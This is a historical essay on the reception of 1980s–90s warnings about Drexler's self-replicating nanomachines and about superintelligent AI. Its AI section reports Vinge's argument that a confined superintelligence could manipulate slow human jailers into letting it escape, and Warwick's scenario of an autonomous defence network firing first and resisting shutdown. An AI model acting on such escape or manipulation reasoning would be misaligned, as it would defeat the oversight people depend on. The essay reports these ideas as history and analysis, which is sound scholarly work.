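# Early warnings about nanotechnology and artificial intelligence: how they were received in the late 1990s, and the dispute over taking speculative risks seriously

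## What was being warned about, and who was warning

In the 1980s and 1990s a small number of engineers, computer scientists and futurists, most of them American, warned that technologies nobody had yet built could end human life. They worried most about two possibilities. One was a molecular machine that copied itself as a bacterium does and spread through the living world faster than anyone could stop it. The other was a computer more intelligent than any person, which might go on to design its own successors. Most of the people giving these warnings wanted the machines built and expected great benefits from them, so the chemists, AI researchers, journalists and officials who had to decide whether to listen had trouble categorizing them.

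The warning about molecular technology reached a wide audience first. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, made it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. He called his subject "nanotechnology", a word that has confused people ever since because most scientists who now use it mean something else.

### The word "nanotechnology"

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of between two and twenty atoms. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for extremely accurate machining, with "preciseness and fineness on the order of 1 nanometer", in the definition that the International Institute for Nanotechnology quotes. He meant the finishing of surfaces, not building objects out of single molecules. The physicist Richard Jones (2011) observes in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that industry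 has since fully achieved what Taniguchi meant.

Before turning to nanotechnology, Drexler worked as a student for the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed settlements in orbit. In *California Dreamin’*, the historian Patrick McCray writes that both men habitually made detailed engineering studies of things that nobody could yet make. In the late 1970s Drexler took inspiration from a 1959 lecture by Richard Feynman, who saw nothing in physics to forbid "maneuvering things atom by atom". Drexler published his first paper on the subject in 1981, calling it molecular engineering. In *Engines* he contrasted bulk technology, which handles enormous numbers of atoms together to make anything from a flint axe to a silicon chip, with molecular technology, which would put each atom in a chosen place. He also called molecular technology "nanotechnology". A later and less ambiguous term, molecular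 manufacturing, means building products by placing reactive molecules mechanically, with atomic precision.

The word's meaning shifted again when chemists, physicists and materials scientists applied it to their own work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Once governments funded nanotechnology, Jones writes, researchers in fields that had existed for decades had a clear incentive to align themselves with it. Most of what laboratories call nanotechnology is nanoscale research of this kind. Its early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, wrote in a technology bulletin that some implications of nanotechnology were practical realities and others still "science fiction", depending on the definition.

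The definition also determines which risks are at issue. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into the subject, it knew of arguments that molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe, but no such arguments about other forms of nanotechnology. Very small particles may be toxic, which is a serious worry, but toxicologists can test for this with materials that already exist.

### The argument of *Engines of Creation*

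Drexler started from the fact that every living cell contains molecular machines called ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and join amino acids one by one into proteins. He proposed that engineers learn to design proteins, make simple machines from them, and use those machines to build better ones out of tougher materials. The final step would be the assembler, a machine with something like an arm that would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to an exact spot on the object under construction, and keep it there until a bond formed. Synthesis in which a machine brings the molecules together is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random.

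In his 1981 paper, Drexler addressed the obvious objection that molecules never hold still. He argued that thermal vibration in a typical structure is small compared with the distance between atoms, so a tool could still reach its target. Freitas and Merkle, two later advocates of the idea, reprint the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Prominent chemists later disputed that assemblers could work at all.

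In Drexler's account, assemblers could build almost anything that natural law permits, including more assemblers. He called anything that copies itself a replicator, whether a bacterium or an assembler with the right instructions. The scheme depended on copying because only enormous numbers of assemblers, working at once, could make anything large enough for a person to pick up. Drexler supposed that an assembler might place a million atoms per second, so a single one would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond.

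Given those numbers, the promises were very large. The Foresight Institute, the nonprofit Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, lists them in its own history: cheap goods made without pollution, cheap access to space, and machines small enough to repair cells, which would cure nearly every disease and make ageing optional. People who would die before such medicine existed might have themselves frozen to wait for it. Drexler also expected progress in artificial intelligence to matter a great deal, because a machine that can place any atom anywhere is of little use until a person or an AI works out which arrangements are worth making.

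The chapter "Engines of Destruction" describes the dangers of the same machinery. Drexler reasoned that if engineers can use materials that evolution never hit upon, they can make replicators hardier than anything alive. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones and cover the ground with inedible foliage. Tough "bacteria" that ate everything could out-compete real bacteria, spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler's circle already called this the grey goo problem. He pointed out that the replicators need be neither grey nor gooey, and that the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a weed.

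Besides accidents, he feared that a state could build replicators as weapons, or that it could use machines to do all its work and policing and no longer need its citizens.

Drexler was thus both promoting the technology and warning about it, as contemporaries could see. COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for owners of home computers, reported that he spent the second half of the book on ways to contain the power he had described in the first. He argued against trying to stop development, because commercial and military competition would bring the technology anyway and a ban in one country would push the work abroad or underground. He thought it better for careful people to develop it first, with sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and enough openness to calm suspicions of an arms programme. His hopes and fears both depended on assemblers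 being possible, so a chemist who thought them impossible had no reason to entertain either. Jones finds it curious that the keenest believers in the radical vision were also the most active in spreading talk of its worst consequences. It is less curious on Drexler's own reasoning, because someone who thinks a machine is inevitable has good reason to worry about it early.

### Sixty-nine billion in ten hours

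Drexler's estimate of how fast replicators could multiply became famous as a measure of the danger, though he put it in a chapter about abundance. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage. He estimated that a replicator's parts, including a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin. Assembling a million atoms per second, the device would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

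Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, so the population grows from one to 2^36, or about 69 billion. If only the original made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

A billion carbon atoms weigh so little that all 69 billion replicators together would come to only about 1.4 milligrams. At the same pace, the population would pass a tonne after 66 doublings, in roughly eighteen hours, and outweigh the Earth after 138, in about thirty-eight. Drexler gave similar figures, a ton within a day and more than a planet within two, and added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before.

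People who repeated the calculation often left out that last remark, which is the important part. The formula doesn't account for raw material, although each doubling uses as much as all the earlier ones combined. It also leaves out the energy a replicator must get from sunlight or fuel to break old bonds and make new ones, and the heat that a dense mass of working machines would have to shed. Real bacteria in a warm flask keep doubling this way for only a few hours. The calculation therefore shows how little time there might be to react if something went wrong, but not that anything would go wrong. For that, Drexler needed the separate claim in the destruction chapter that an artificial replicator could live in the open, feed on living matter and outcompete the organisms already there. Robert Freitas made a first attempt to quantify the physical limits only later, in *Some Limits to Global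 Ecophagy* (2000).

Writers had imagined self-copying machines displacing life since the 1910s, according to the survey in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler described how such machines would work, how big they would be and how fast they would multiply, which gave scientists specific claims to criticize.

### The intelligence explosion

The warning about machine intelligence is similar but older. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Later writers quote the version by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

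Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it odd that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He gave the condition about control only half a sentence, and he did not oppose building the machine, just as Drexler did not oppose assemblers. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building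 one early.

Good's argument has a gap much like the one in the replicator calculation. It gives a reason to think each machine could improve on the last, but doesn't establish how large the improvement would be or how long it would take. If each step is harder than the one before, or has to wait for new hardware or slow experiments, the explosion may be gradual. Good thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

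In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up the part that Good had passed over. He had first published the idea ten years earlier in *Omni* magazine, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. At a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he now predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working. It might come through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

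Vinge rejected the idea that a machine of the kind Good described would be docile. He argued that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Drexler, who also expected superhuman machines and thought them dangerous, had suggested physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One day for the jailers would feel like about 2,700 years to the prisoner, who would have time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. Any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the less restricted, more dangerous machines. He thought laws against building such machines would fail for the same reason, because they would only ensure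 that someone else built them first.

That is Drexler's premise about competition, and both men used it to dismiss a ban. Neither proved it, though Vinge did describe how he might be wrong. He reported that at a 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people supposed, in which case the computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

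### Danger without an accident record

Self-copying assemblers and superintelligence (a machine far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) are both speculative risks, meaning possible harms from a technology that does not yet exist or a mechanism nobody has observed. There is therefore no accident record from which to estimate them. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there were no outbreaks of grey goo to count in 1986 and no intelligence explosions to count in 1993.

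The warners had to reason from physical law, from trends in computer hardware, and from analogies with bacteria or with the way humans treat other animals. Drexler cautioned that known science could show that a machine was possible, but not when anyone would build it, by what route or at what cost. A critic could accept all his calculations and still ask why the danger deserved attention now, or who would ever choose to make a replicator that could live in the wild.

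### The Extropians and the Foresight Institute

Both warnings circulated for years among people who knew one another's work. The Extropians, a 1990s movement centred on an email list, favoured radical technological enhancement of human beings and discussed these dangers early. The groups enthusiastic about space settlement, nanotechnology and longer life overlapped a good deal in those years, and McCray describes how they kept in touch through newsletters and email and built on the same books. They also questioned their own leading thinkers. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, hosted on the economist Robin Hanson's web pages, one contributor disputes the idea that a superhuman mind must be wholly unpredictable. The contributor grants that people might be to such a mind as ants are to people, but argues that even an ant can get some things about human behaviour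 right.

The Foresight Institute was older and more formal. Drexler and his wife Christine Peterson, who had trained as a chemical engineer, founded it in Palo Alto in 1986, the year *Engines* came out, to help bring about the benefits of the coming technologies and prevent their misuse. Its first members came largely from the movement for space settlement. McCray reports that its money came from Silicon Valley, including from John Walker of the design-software firm Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus, and in small sums from programmers who had done well when their companies went public. Peterson explained the appeal by saying that people used to controlling bits loved the thought of doing the same with atoms. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the physicist Gerald Feinberg, who sat on the institute's board, also advocated cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of revival. Their association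 with Drexler hurt his standing with academic scientists.

Foresight nevertheless tried hard to win those scientists over. It held its first research conference in October 1989, and from 1993 it gave prizes named after Feynman for work towards atomically precise construction. Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech, won the first for modelling a tool that could remove a hydrogen atom from a surface. In 1996 the institute announced a $250,000 grand prize for a working robotic arm and a computing device at the nanometre scale, but no one had claimed it twenty years later.

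By then Drexler and others had replaced the picture of free-roaming assemblers with a sealed factory about the size of a microwave oven, because they considered swarms an inefficient way to make things. But the earlier picture persisted. In its own history, the Foresight Institute concedes that the "gray goo problem" became a major obstacle to scientists taking Drexler's proposal seriously. It says they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible, or to have the public expect medical miracles they saw no way to deliver.

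## 1986 to 1999: how scientists and journalists received Drexler's nanotechnology

Scientists hardly mentioned grey goo in print during the thirteen years after *Engines of Creation*. They questioned whether assemblers could work at all, and some made fun of the people who thought they could. Even this criticism took a while to start. When the *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine, ran a four-part debate on nanotechnology in the summer of 1990, Kevin Kelly said in his introduction that public discussion had so far assumed the technology was inevitable. He called it a relief to have "any technical challenge".

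### The debate in the *Whole Earth Review*

The challenger was Simson Garfinkel, a reporter who had studied chemistry at MIT. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) recalled a student club there, the Nanotechnology Study Group, whose handouts showed gears and bearings drawn atom by atom. Its members were computer scientists. They assumed that if these gears failed, others would work, and went straight to discussing what such machines might do for medicine or war, or what would happen if an army of them got out of control. Garfinkel called them forerunners of "today's cult of Nanotechnology". He capitalized the word throughout to distinguish Drexler's vision from the fine-scale engineering that chip-makers already called nanotechnology.

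Garfinkel's main objection was that nanotechnology's proponents treated atoms like the styrofoam balls in a model. Robert Silby, a professor of chemistry at MIT, told him that Drexler handled molecules as mechanical parts: "He bangs them and they go." Real molecules bend and vibrate. Garfinkel also saw problems with the assembler's arm. A lone atom is so reactive that it would stick to the arm, and removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Small groups of atoms are easier to handle, and proteins do it all the time, but each protein fits only one or two kinds of group, so an arm that could grip anything looked doubtful. The arm also couldn't see what it was reaching for. Visible light has a wavelength fifty to a hundred times the size of a molecule, and he doubted that so small a machine could emit an X-ray instead without breaking apart. Cells don't need to see, because heat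 throws molecules through trillions of positions a second until one happens to fit. Garfinkel thought any machine on this scale would have to rely on the same process.

Drexler conceded that he had sometimes written as if assemblers would stack single atoms, when he meant that they would apply reactive molecules, each leaving behind one atom or a few. He agreed that assemblers would not be able to see, but compared them to factory robots, which usually take parts that arrive on a belt already facing the right way instead of searching for them in a bin. An assembler's arm would work the same way, using a limited set of specialised tools on standard handles. The process would rely on random motion only at the start, when binding sites like those on proteins picked raw molecules out of the surrounding liquid. On vibration, he said that everything vibrates and that he had calculated how much.

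One disagreement was narrow enough to settle. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, had told Garfinkel that Drexler's design for a mechanical computer included structures that "can't possibly exist". The part he objected to resembled cyclobutadiene, a square of four carbon atoms that starts reacting with itself at about 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that this happens only when two such molecules meet, and that parts fixed inside a machine never would. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed. Garfinkel still insisted that the rings were unstable because their bonds met at too sharp an angle, but that alone doesn't make a molecule fall apart. Cyclobutane, a four-carbon ring with similarly strained corners, is a stable gas at room temperature. Drexler won the point, but it established only that a part would be stable inside a machine that nobody could build.

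Drexler answered Garfinkel's better questions less well. Garfinkel asked how a machine would repair itself, and Drexler did not reply. Garfinkel also pointed out that biology uses a specially shaped protein for nearly every molecular fragment, and asked how a few tools could make a wide variety of products. Drexler said that chemists, living organisms and home workshops all do this. But chemists use shelves full of reagents, and cells use thousands of enzymes.

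Garfinkel and Drexler also disagreed about who had to prove what. Garfinkel complained that nobody can prove a thing impossible, because if he refuted one arrangement of atoms, Drexler would simply produce another. Drexler complained that his critics were always unnamed "many scientists", and that each specific objection failed when he looked into it. Both complaints were fair. Garfinkel reported that when he showed the papers to chemists and physicists, many laughed and others refused to comment on what they saw as science fiction. Drexler said he was practising engineering, not science. He compared himself to the British Interplanetary Society, whose members worked out in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. Such a study can show that a machine breaks no physical law, which is all Drexler said he wanted to show, but it cannot provide the laboratory results a chemist might ask for.

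The chemists were kinder than Garfinkel's phrase about a cult suggests. Danheiser thought the enthusiasts were doing "a great service" by making chemistry glamorous to teenagers, and said he was reluctant to dampen their enthusiasm. James Nowick, a doctoral student, was harsher. He disliked seeing someone become a visionary "without actually doing anything", though he was willing to accept the drawings as an architect's sketch.

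Drexler ended his first reply by saying that reporters kept mistaking him for a salesman. "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it," he wrote, and he reminded readers that *Engines* had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Garfinkel's long response did not mention the chapter.

### *Nanosystems* and the Senate hearing

Drexler published his full technical answer in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. His reply to Silby uses textbook physics to quantify his 1981 argument about thermal vibration. He treats the assembler's arm as a spring. Heat makes the tip move about its resting position, and the average square of its displacement is kT/s, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, the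 tip typically strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm that steady would very rarely put a molecule down one atom out of place.

The calculation is sound, but it depends on the arm being stiff. Drexler had in mind a stubby arm made of something like diamond, because a floppy chain of protein would move much further out of position. The obvious way to make such an arm is with an assembler, so he could say a good deal about how a finished machine would behave but much less about how anyone would make the first one.

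Politicians were more interested than chemists. On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was days away from becoming Bill Clinton's running mate and had plainly read up on the subject. The science writer Ed Regis described the hearing in "It's a Small, Small World", an article in *Reason* drawn from his book *Nano* (1995). Gore asked when the technology would arrive. Drexler disliked the question but answered that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications. According to Regis, the press reported none of it. An editor at *Time* explained that the magazine covered things that actually happened, "not things that are just supposed to happen".

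Regis also collected opinions from scientists. Calvin Quate, an electrical engineer at Stanford, said Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. Kurt Mislow, a chemist at Princeton, called the idea hand-waving that anyone could do. Other sceptics argued from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that nobody could hold an atom in place, but physicists at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California had already done so in 1989, when they dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials. Xenon barely reacts with anything, however, so the experiment did not show that a machine could make atoms form chosen bonds.

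Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston who had helped discover the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms, admired Drexler. In 1993 he was the driving force behind a nanotechnology initiative at Rice. "I'm a fan of his," he told Regis, adding that he had given Drexler's books to the university's governors. Engineering & Science (2005), Caltech's magazine, notes that Smalley credited *Engines* with getting him actively interested in the field even after he had come to despise the book's central idea. The magazine overstates the book's influence by tracing his Nobel Prize to it, because he won the prize for a discovery made in 1985, the year before *Engines* appeared.

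### Two reviews in 1995

Two British chemists responded to Regis's book. In Times Higher Education's *Drexler* (1995), Peter Atkins, who taught at Oxford, jokingly proposed moving Christmas to Drexler's birthday, 25 April, and calling the current year 40 *anno Drexler*. Most of the review is similar satire, including a kitchen appliance that turns old tyres into filet mignon encrusted with rubies, but Atkins also had a serious objection. Whenever a proposed part turned out to be too wobbly or too reactive, he thought, the visionaries just told chemists to strengthen the bonds or calm the reaction, as if bonds were adjustable. He expected something like nanotechnology to arrive, but not by such "cavalier chemistry". He also recognised that a reviewer who calls a book science fiction looks small-minded, because science fiction does sometimes come true, while one who believes it looks gullible.

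Atkins compared the book to the Daedalus columns, which for years had amused readers of *New Scientist* and then *Nature* by stretching real science into absurd inventions. The chemist David Jones, who wrote them, had reviewed the same book in *Nature* that spring. He was well placed to judge far-fetched schemes, because in 1966 he had proposed hollow carbon molecules as a joke, and Smalley's group later found some.

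Jones asked how an assembler would locate each atom and itself, where its power would come from, and how it would hold single atoms, which combine at once with air, water, each other or the assembler. Until somebody answered these questions, he saw no need to take nanotechnology seriously, and he counted it as part of the freak show of over-optimistic forecasting.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and a director of the Foresight Institute, posted a rebuttal online. An admirer wrote that he had "demolished" the review, in a letter preserved in Foresight's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*. Some of Jones's questions have ready answers. An arm bolted to a frame doesn't need to search for its tip, because a computer can keep count of its movements, as in a car factory. And Drexler had told Garfinkel in 1990 that assemblers would not handle loose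 atoms. But Regis was still describing robots that worked with atoms "one at a time", as Drexler had in *Engines*, so Jones was criticising the version that most people had read.

### The quarrel with *Scientific American*

Merkle soon had a larger target in *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a six-page news story in the April 1996 issue of *Scientific American*. Gary Stix, a staff writer, had attended Foresight's fourth research conference. The summary that the magazine still prints under the title contrasts the "nanoists" and their "prophecy" of global abundance with researchers who actually worked at the scale of a billionth of a metre, which gives a fair idea of the tone. Readers who wrote in to complain said that Stix had likened the conference audience to acolytes and Drexler to Mr Peabody, the professorial dog in an American cartoon.

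Stix reported a technical case against assemblers, drawn mainly from Jones's review. He also reported that many researchers who manipulated atoms discounted Drexler's programme. He finished with a long quotation from Richard Feynman about "cargo cult science". Feynman had described Pacific islanders who saw planes bring goods during the war and wanted the planes to return. They copied the form of an airfield perfectly, with runways, fires along them and a man in a hut wearing wooden headphones, but no planes landed.

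Stix's use of Feynman's term was pointed, because nanotechnologists regarded Feynman as their founder and had just named their grand prize after him. His son Carl, a computer scientist, wrote to object. He said that he had talked with his father about nanotechnology at length, and that calling it cargo-cult science because its devices did not yet exist was as absurd as saying the same of astronautics before Sputnik. Carl had a stake in the matter, since he had helped to set the conditions for the prize. His comparison was also generous, because engineers had been flying liquid-fuelled rockets for about thirty years before Sputnik, while assemblers existed in 1996 only as drawings and computer models. But he was right that Stix had stretched the original point. Richard Feynman was talking about honesty, and about researchers who fail to report whatever might count against their results. Planning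 a machine that nobody has built is not dishonest, and Drexler had urged audiences at his technical talks to be "harshly critical" of anything labelled nanotechnology, beginning with his own ideas.

Most of what is known about the rest of the quarrel comes from one of the parties, the Foresight Institute, whose chronology has four rounds and presents Foresight as the winner of each. By this account, Merkle's rebuttal of the whole article went online on 19 March, when the magazine had put only two paragraphs of the original on the web. On 5 April the magazine told Foresight to publish no quotations from the story, and said that the "proper way" to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight refused, saying its quotations were fair use under copyright law. In 2002, when the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg posted the magazine's criticism of him in full, the magazine made a similar complaint and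 said it was protecting its copyright. It may have seen Merkle's page the same way. But if the demand covered every quotation, it was foolish, because nobody can rebut an article without quoting it.

John Rennie, the editor-in-chief, replied on 10 May. According to Foresight's summary, he offered no technical support for the magazine's view but said he could find some if he tried. Foresight posted his letter with a rebuttal inserted and added, "We had fun writing this." Merkle pointed out that Rennie had left out David Jones, whom Stix had relied on for his science.

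Late in May the magazine published a new article on its website, with links to work at Caltech, IBM and the Naval Research Laboratory. Foresight says this "amounts to a correction", but what the editors wrote in August suggests they didn't see it as one. That month the magazine printed four letters under the heading "Mega-discord over nanotech". One was Carl Feynman's, slightly edited. In the others, Edward Reifman complained that Stix had taken a remark of his out of context, Drexler directed readers to the online critique, and James Haw of Texas A&M University supported Stix's article. The editors added that anyone who read the critique would find "little in the way of specific cited errors".

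Foresight also posted seventeen letters of its own choosing, all hostile to the article. They are less independent than they look, because nine have the web address of Merkle's rebuttal in their headers, which suggests that the writers sent them directly from that page. Two came from donors to the Feynman prize, and several from people at software and computer companies. Most of the complaints are about manners, and are justified, but a few letters also deal with the substance. David Forrest, a materials engineer, ranked six kinds of "nanotechnology" by how much a person controls the path of each atom. Etching a chip came first, followed by ordinary chemistry, self-assembling films, proteins made by ribosomes, atoms moved with a microscope, and finally molecular manufacturing, which Forrest granted was the only one that did not exist. Robert Alfieri of Silicon Graphics said the only thing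 in the way was "a challenging bootstrapping problem", which understates the difficulty that *Nanosystems* had left open.

Foresight's side could be rude as well. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall sarcastically congratulated Stix on filling "a much-needed gap" in the history of forecasting and suggested "Nanotechnology is utter bilge" as a better ending for the article.

A year later, in April 1997, the magazine's website published a more favourable article. It described simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Al Globus and colleagues had modelled gears made from carbon tubes. The article called molecule-sized machine parts "certainly plausible" and said they might arrive sooner than most people expected. Foresight took this as vindication, though the gears had only been simulated, and the same kind of evidence had failed to impress Stix.

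### The Foresight conference of November 1998

Mainstream scientists were meanwhile attending Foresight's meetings. The first, in 1989, drew about 150 people, and more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reported that 325 people met at a Palo Alto hotel in November 1997, with Smalley as keynote speaker. A year later the keynote speaker was Steven Chu of Stanford, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on manipulating atoms. Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported about 300 registered attendees, including roughly 40 from corporate research groups and more than 120 from universities or government laboratories. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, sponsored a forum.

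Drexler did not enjoy his success. He opened his lunchtime speech by recalling that his mentor Marvin Minsky had recommended rudeness as a way to advance science, and then followed that advice. He dismissed earlier magazine articles as "attack pieces". He said he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one. He insisted that "there is no controversy" about nanotechnology, saying he had asked for technical criticisms and found none that stood up. The audience listened politely and nobody argued. One researcher said afterwards that he didn't believe in anyone's utopia, and that it reminded him of the 1930s magazines that promised everyone a gyrocopter.

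The magazine easily showed that the claim of no controversy was wrong. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist known for getting molecules to assemble themselves, told *Technology Review* that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew, though he credited Drexler with being willing to imagine such a world. Smalley, who had been handing out Drexler's books five years earlier, said they had had "a tremendous effect on the field", but that Drexler had become "almost a bystander" at the meetings he founded as they improved scientifically.

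Smalley gave a reason in a companion article, Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999). A dozen or so neighbours pull on an atom at the site of a reaction, and a machine directing the reaction would have to control the motion of each of them in three dimensions. This objection is more serious than most that Drexler had faced before, because it concerns the chemistry and doesn't depend on loose atoms or on machines that can see. C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, reported that Smalley later set out two objections, which he called the "fat fingers problem" and the "sticky fingers problem".

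Donald Eigler, the IBM physicist who had spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, dismissed Drexler's work without giving reasons, though enthusiasts had cited his experiment as support for years. He said that Drexler had had no influence on nanoscience and that his ideas, from the little he had seen of them, were "nanofanciful". Mark Reed of Yale objected, correctly, that no experiment had verified any of Drexler's ideas. Merkle replied that theory and computer models showed assemblers could work. He said computer scientists were comfortable with the idea because "You can do it on a computer", but conceded that chemists and physicists would take time to convince.

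*Technology Review* also blamed Foresight's connection with cryonics. Merkle was a director of Alcor, a nonprofit organisation that freezes the dead, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. In his speech Drexler called it a "national disgrace" that health policy made no provision for freezing people. Merkle told the magazine that customers hoped to have their mental "software" loaded into better hardware. Both men thought cryonics followed from the promise of cell repair, but it gave a chemist who already doubted the machines a reason to doubt the people as well. Reza Ghadiri, a biochemist at the Scripps Research Institute, said he wanted the spotlight on the science, not the personalities. It is hard to tell how much harm the association did, because the magazine named no one who had stayed away over it, and more than half of those at the conference had come from the laboratories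 it had supposedly put off.

### The neglected dangers

Almost all of this criticism was about the promises. Garfinkel described assemblers as the ultimate weapon in one sentence and then went back to whether their arms would work. In its 1999 articles, *Technology Review* gave one sentence to Drexler's warning about weapons and asked no scientist to comment on it. None of the seventeen letters that Foresight posted in 1996 mentions a replicator getting loose. Regis reported that Drexler had kept quiet about his idea for three or four years because the risks frightened him, but Regis thought boredom might be worse, and consulted a psychologist about life in a world without work. Atkins was unusual in naming the danger at all. He wrote in his last sentence that nobody yet needed to worry about "assemblers gone feral, disassembling us to grey goo".

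Freitas and Merkle later remarked that calling assemblers impossible "conveniently eliminates" any worry about weapons made with them. The claim does remove that worry, but this isn't evidence that critics made it for that reason. A chemist who sincerely believed that assemblers would never work had no reason to ask what damage they might do.

Those who did ask were mostly policy analysts. Richard Smith, a graduate student at Virginia Tech who hoped the technology would succeed, compared the official reports in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith, 1998). He found that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had given "molecular machines" two pages in 1991. Its analysts thought such machines were decades away, but noted the risk of accident or abuse and suggested that a working "protoassembler" would be the signal for more regulation.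 In 1995 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, recommended that a panel of experts from several disciplines find out whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In 1996 a National Academy of Sciences panel produced a report on self-assembling materials that never used the word "nanotechnology" or cited Drexler. An official at the National Science Foundation suspected that the panel had wanted to avoid a fringe subject. When Smith wrote to ask, the panel's chairman replied that he wouldn't read much into it, since to him the word meant semiconductors.

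Smith doubted that regulators could safely wait for a protoassembler. He suggested a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. He wrote that, as of April 1998, the United States had no unclassified effort to watch the field for risks.

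## 1993 to 2000: how warnings about machine intelligence were received

Chemists had told Drexler that his machines would never work. People who predicted superintelligent computers more often heard that a computer could never be conscious, which leaves open whether such a computer would be dangerous. The forecasters were partly to blame for the confusion, because they didn't agree on what they were forecasting. Of four prominent forecasters in the years after Vinge's 1993 talk, one was frightened, one expected a war, one was content for machines to replace humanity, and one expected people to merge with machines.

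### Four forecasts

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, feared intelligent machines. His book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997. The next day, in *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people dominate the earth only because they are cleverer than other animals, many of which are stronger or faster. He granted that machines might never be conscious in the way people are, but said this would not stop them from becoming more intelligent. He imagined a defence network that responds to an attack by launching missiles without human involvement. An intelligent network might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too.

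Warwick expected readers to object that somebody could switch the machine off. He replied that a country that did so would leave itself open to attack, and that nobody could switch off the Internet either, because people depended on it too much. This is the best part of his essay, since the argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious. The ending is weaker, because he foresaw "human farms and maybe even human pets" without explaining why machines would keep either.

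Warwick's predicted dates varied. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) said that robots could match human intelligence in ten years and that the world urgently needed an anti-proliferation treaty. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), Warwick put computers with the power of a human brain twenty to thirty years away. As a remedy, he proposed connecting human brains to machines before the machines got ahead.

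Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build an artificial brain at a laboratory in Kyoto, feared that people would fight each other over future intelligent machines, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He predicted that humanity would split late in the twenty-first century into "Cosmists", who wanted to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would go to war to prevent it, and that billions would die. Despite misgivings, he sided with the Cosmists.

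Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought machines might well replace people and did not much mind. "Rather quickly, they could displace us from existence," he wrote in *Robot* (1998), in a passage Killheffer quoted in *Books*, a 1999 review column in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", who would inherit its culture instead of its genes and would probably treat their parents kindly. He had said much the same in an earlier book, which he recalled a few angry reviewers calling "horrific" and "immoral" (quoted in Analog, 1999).

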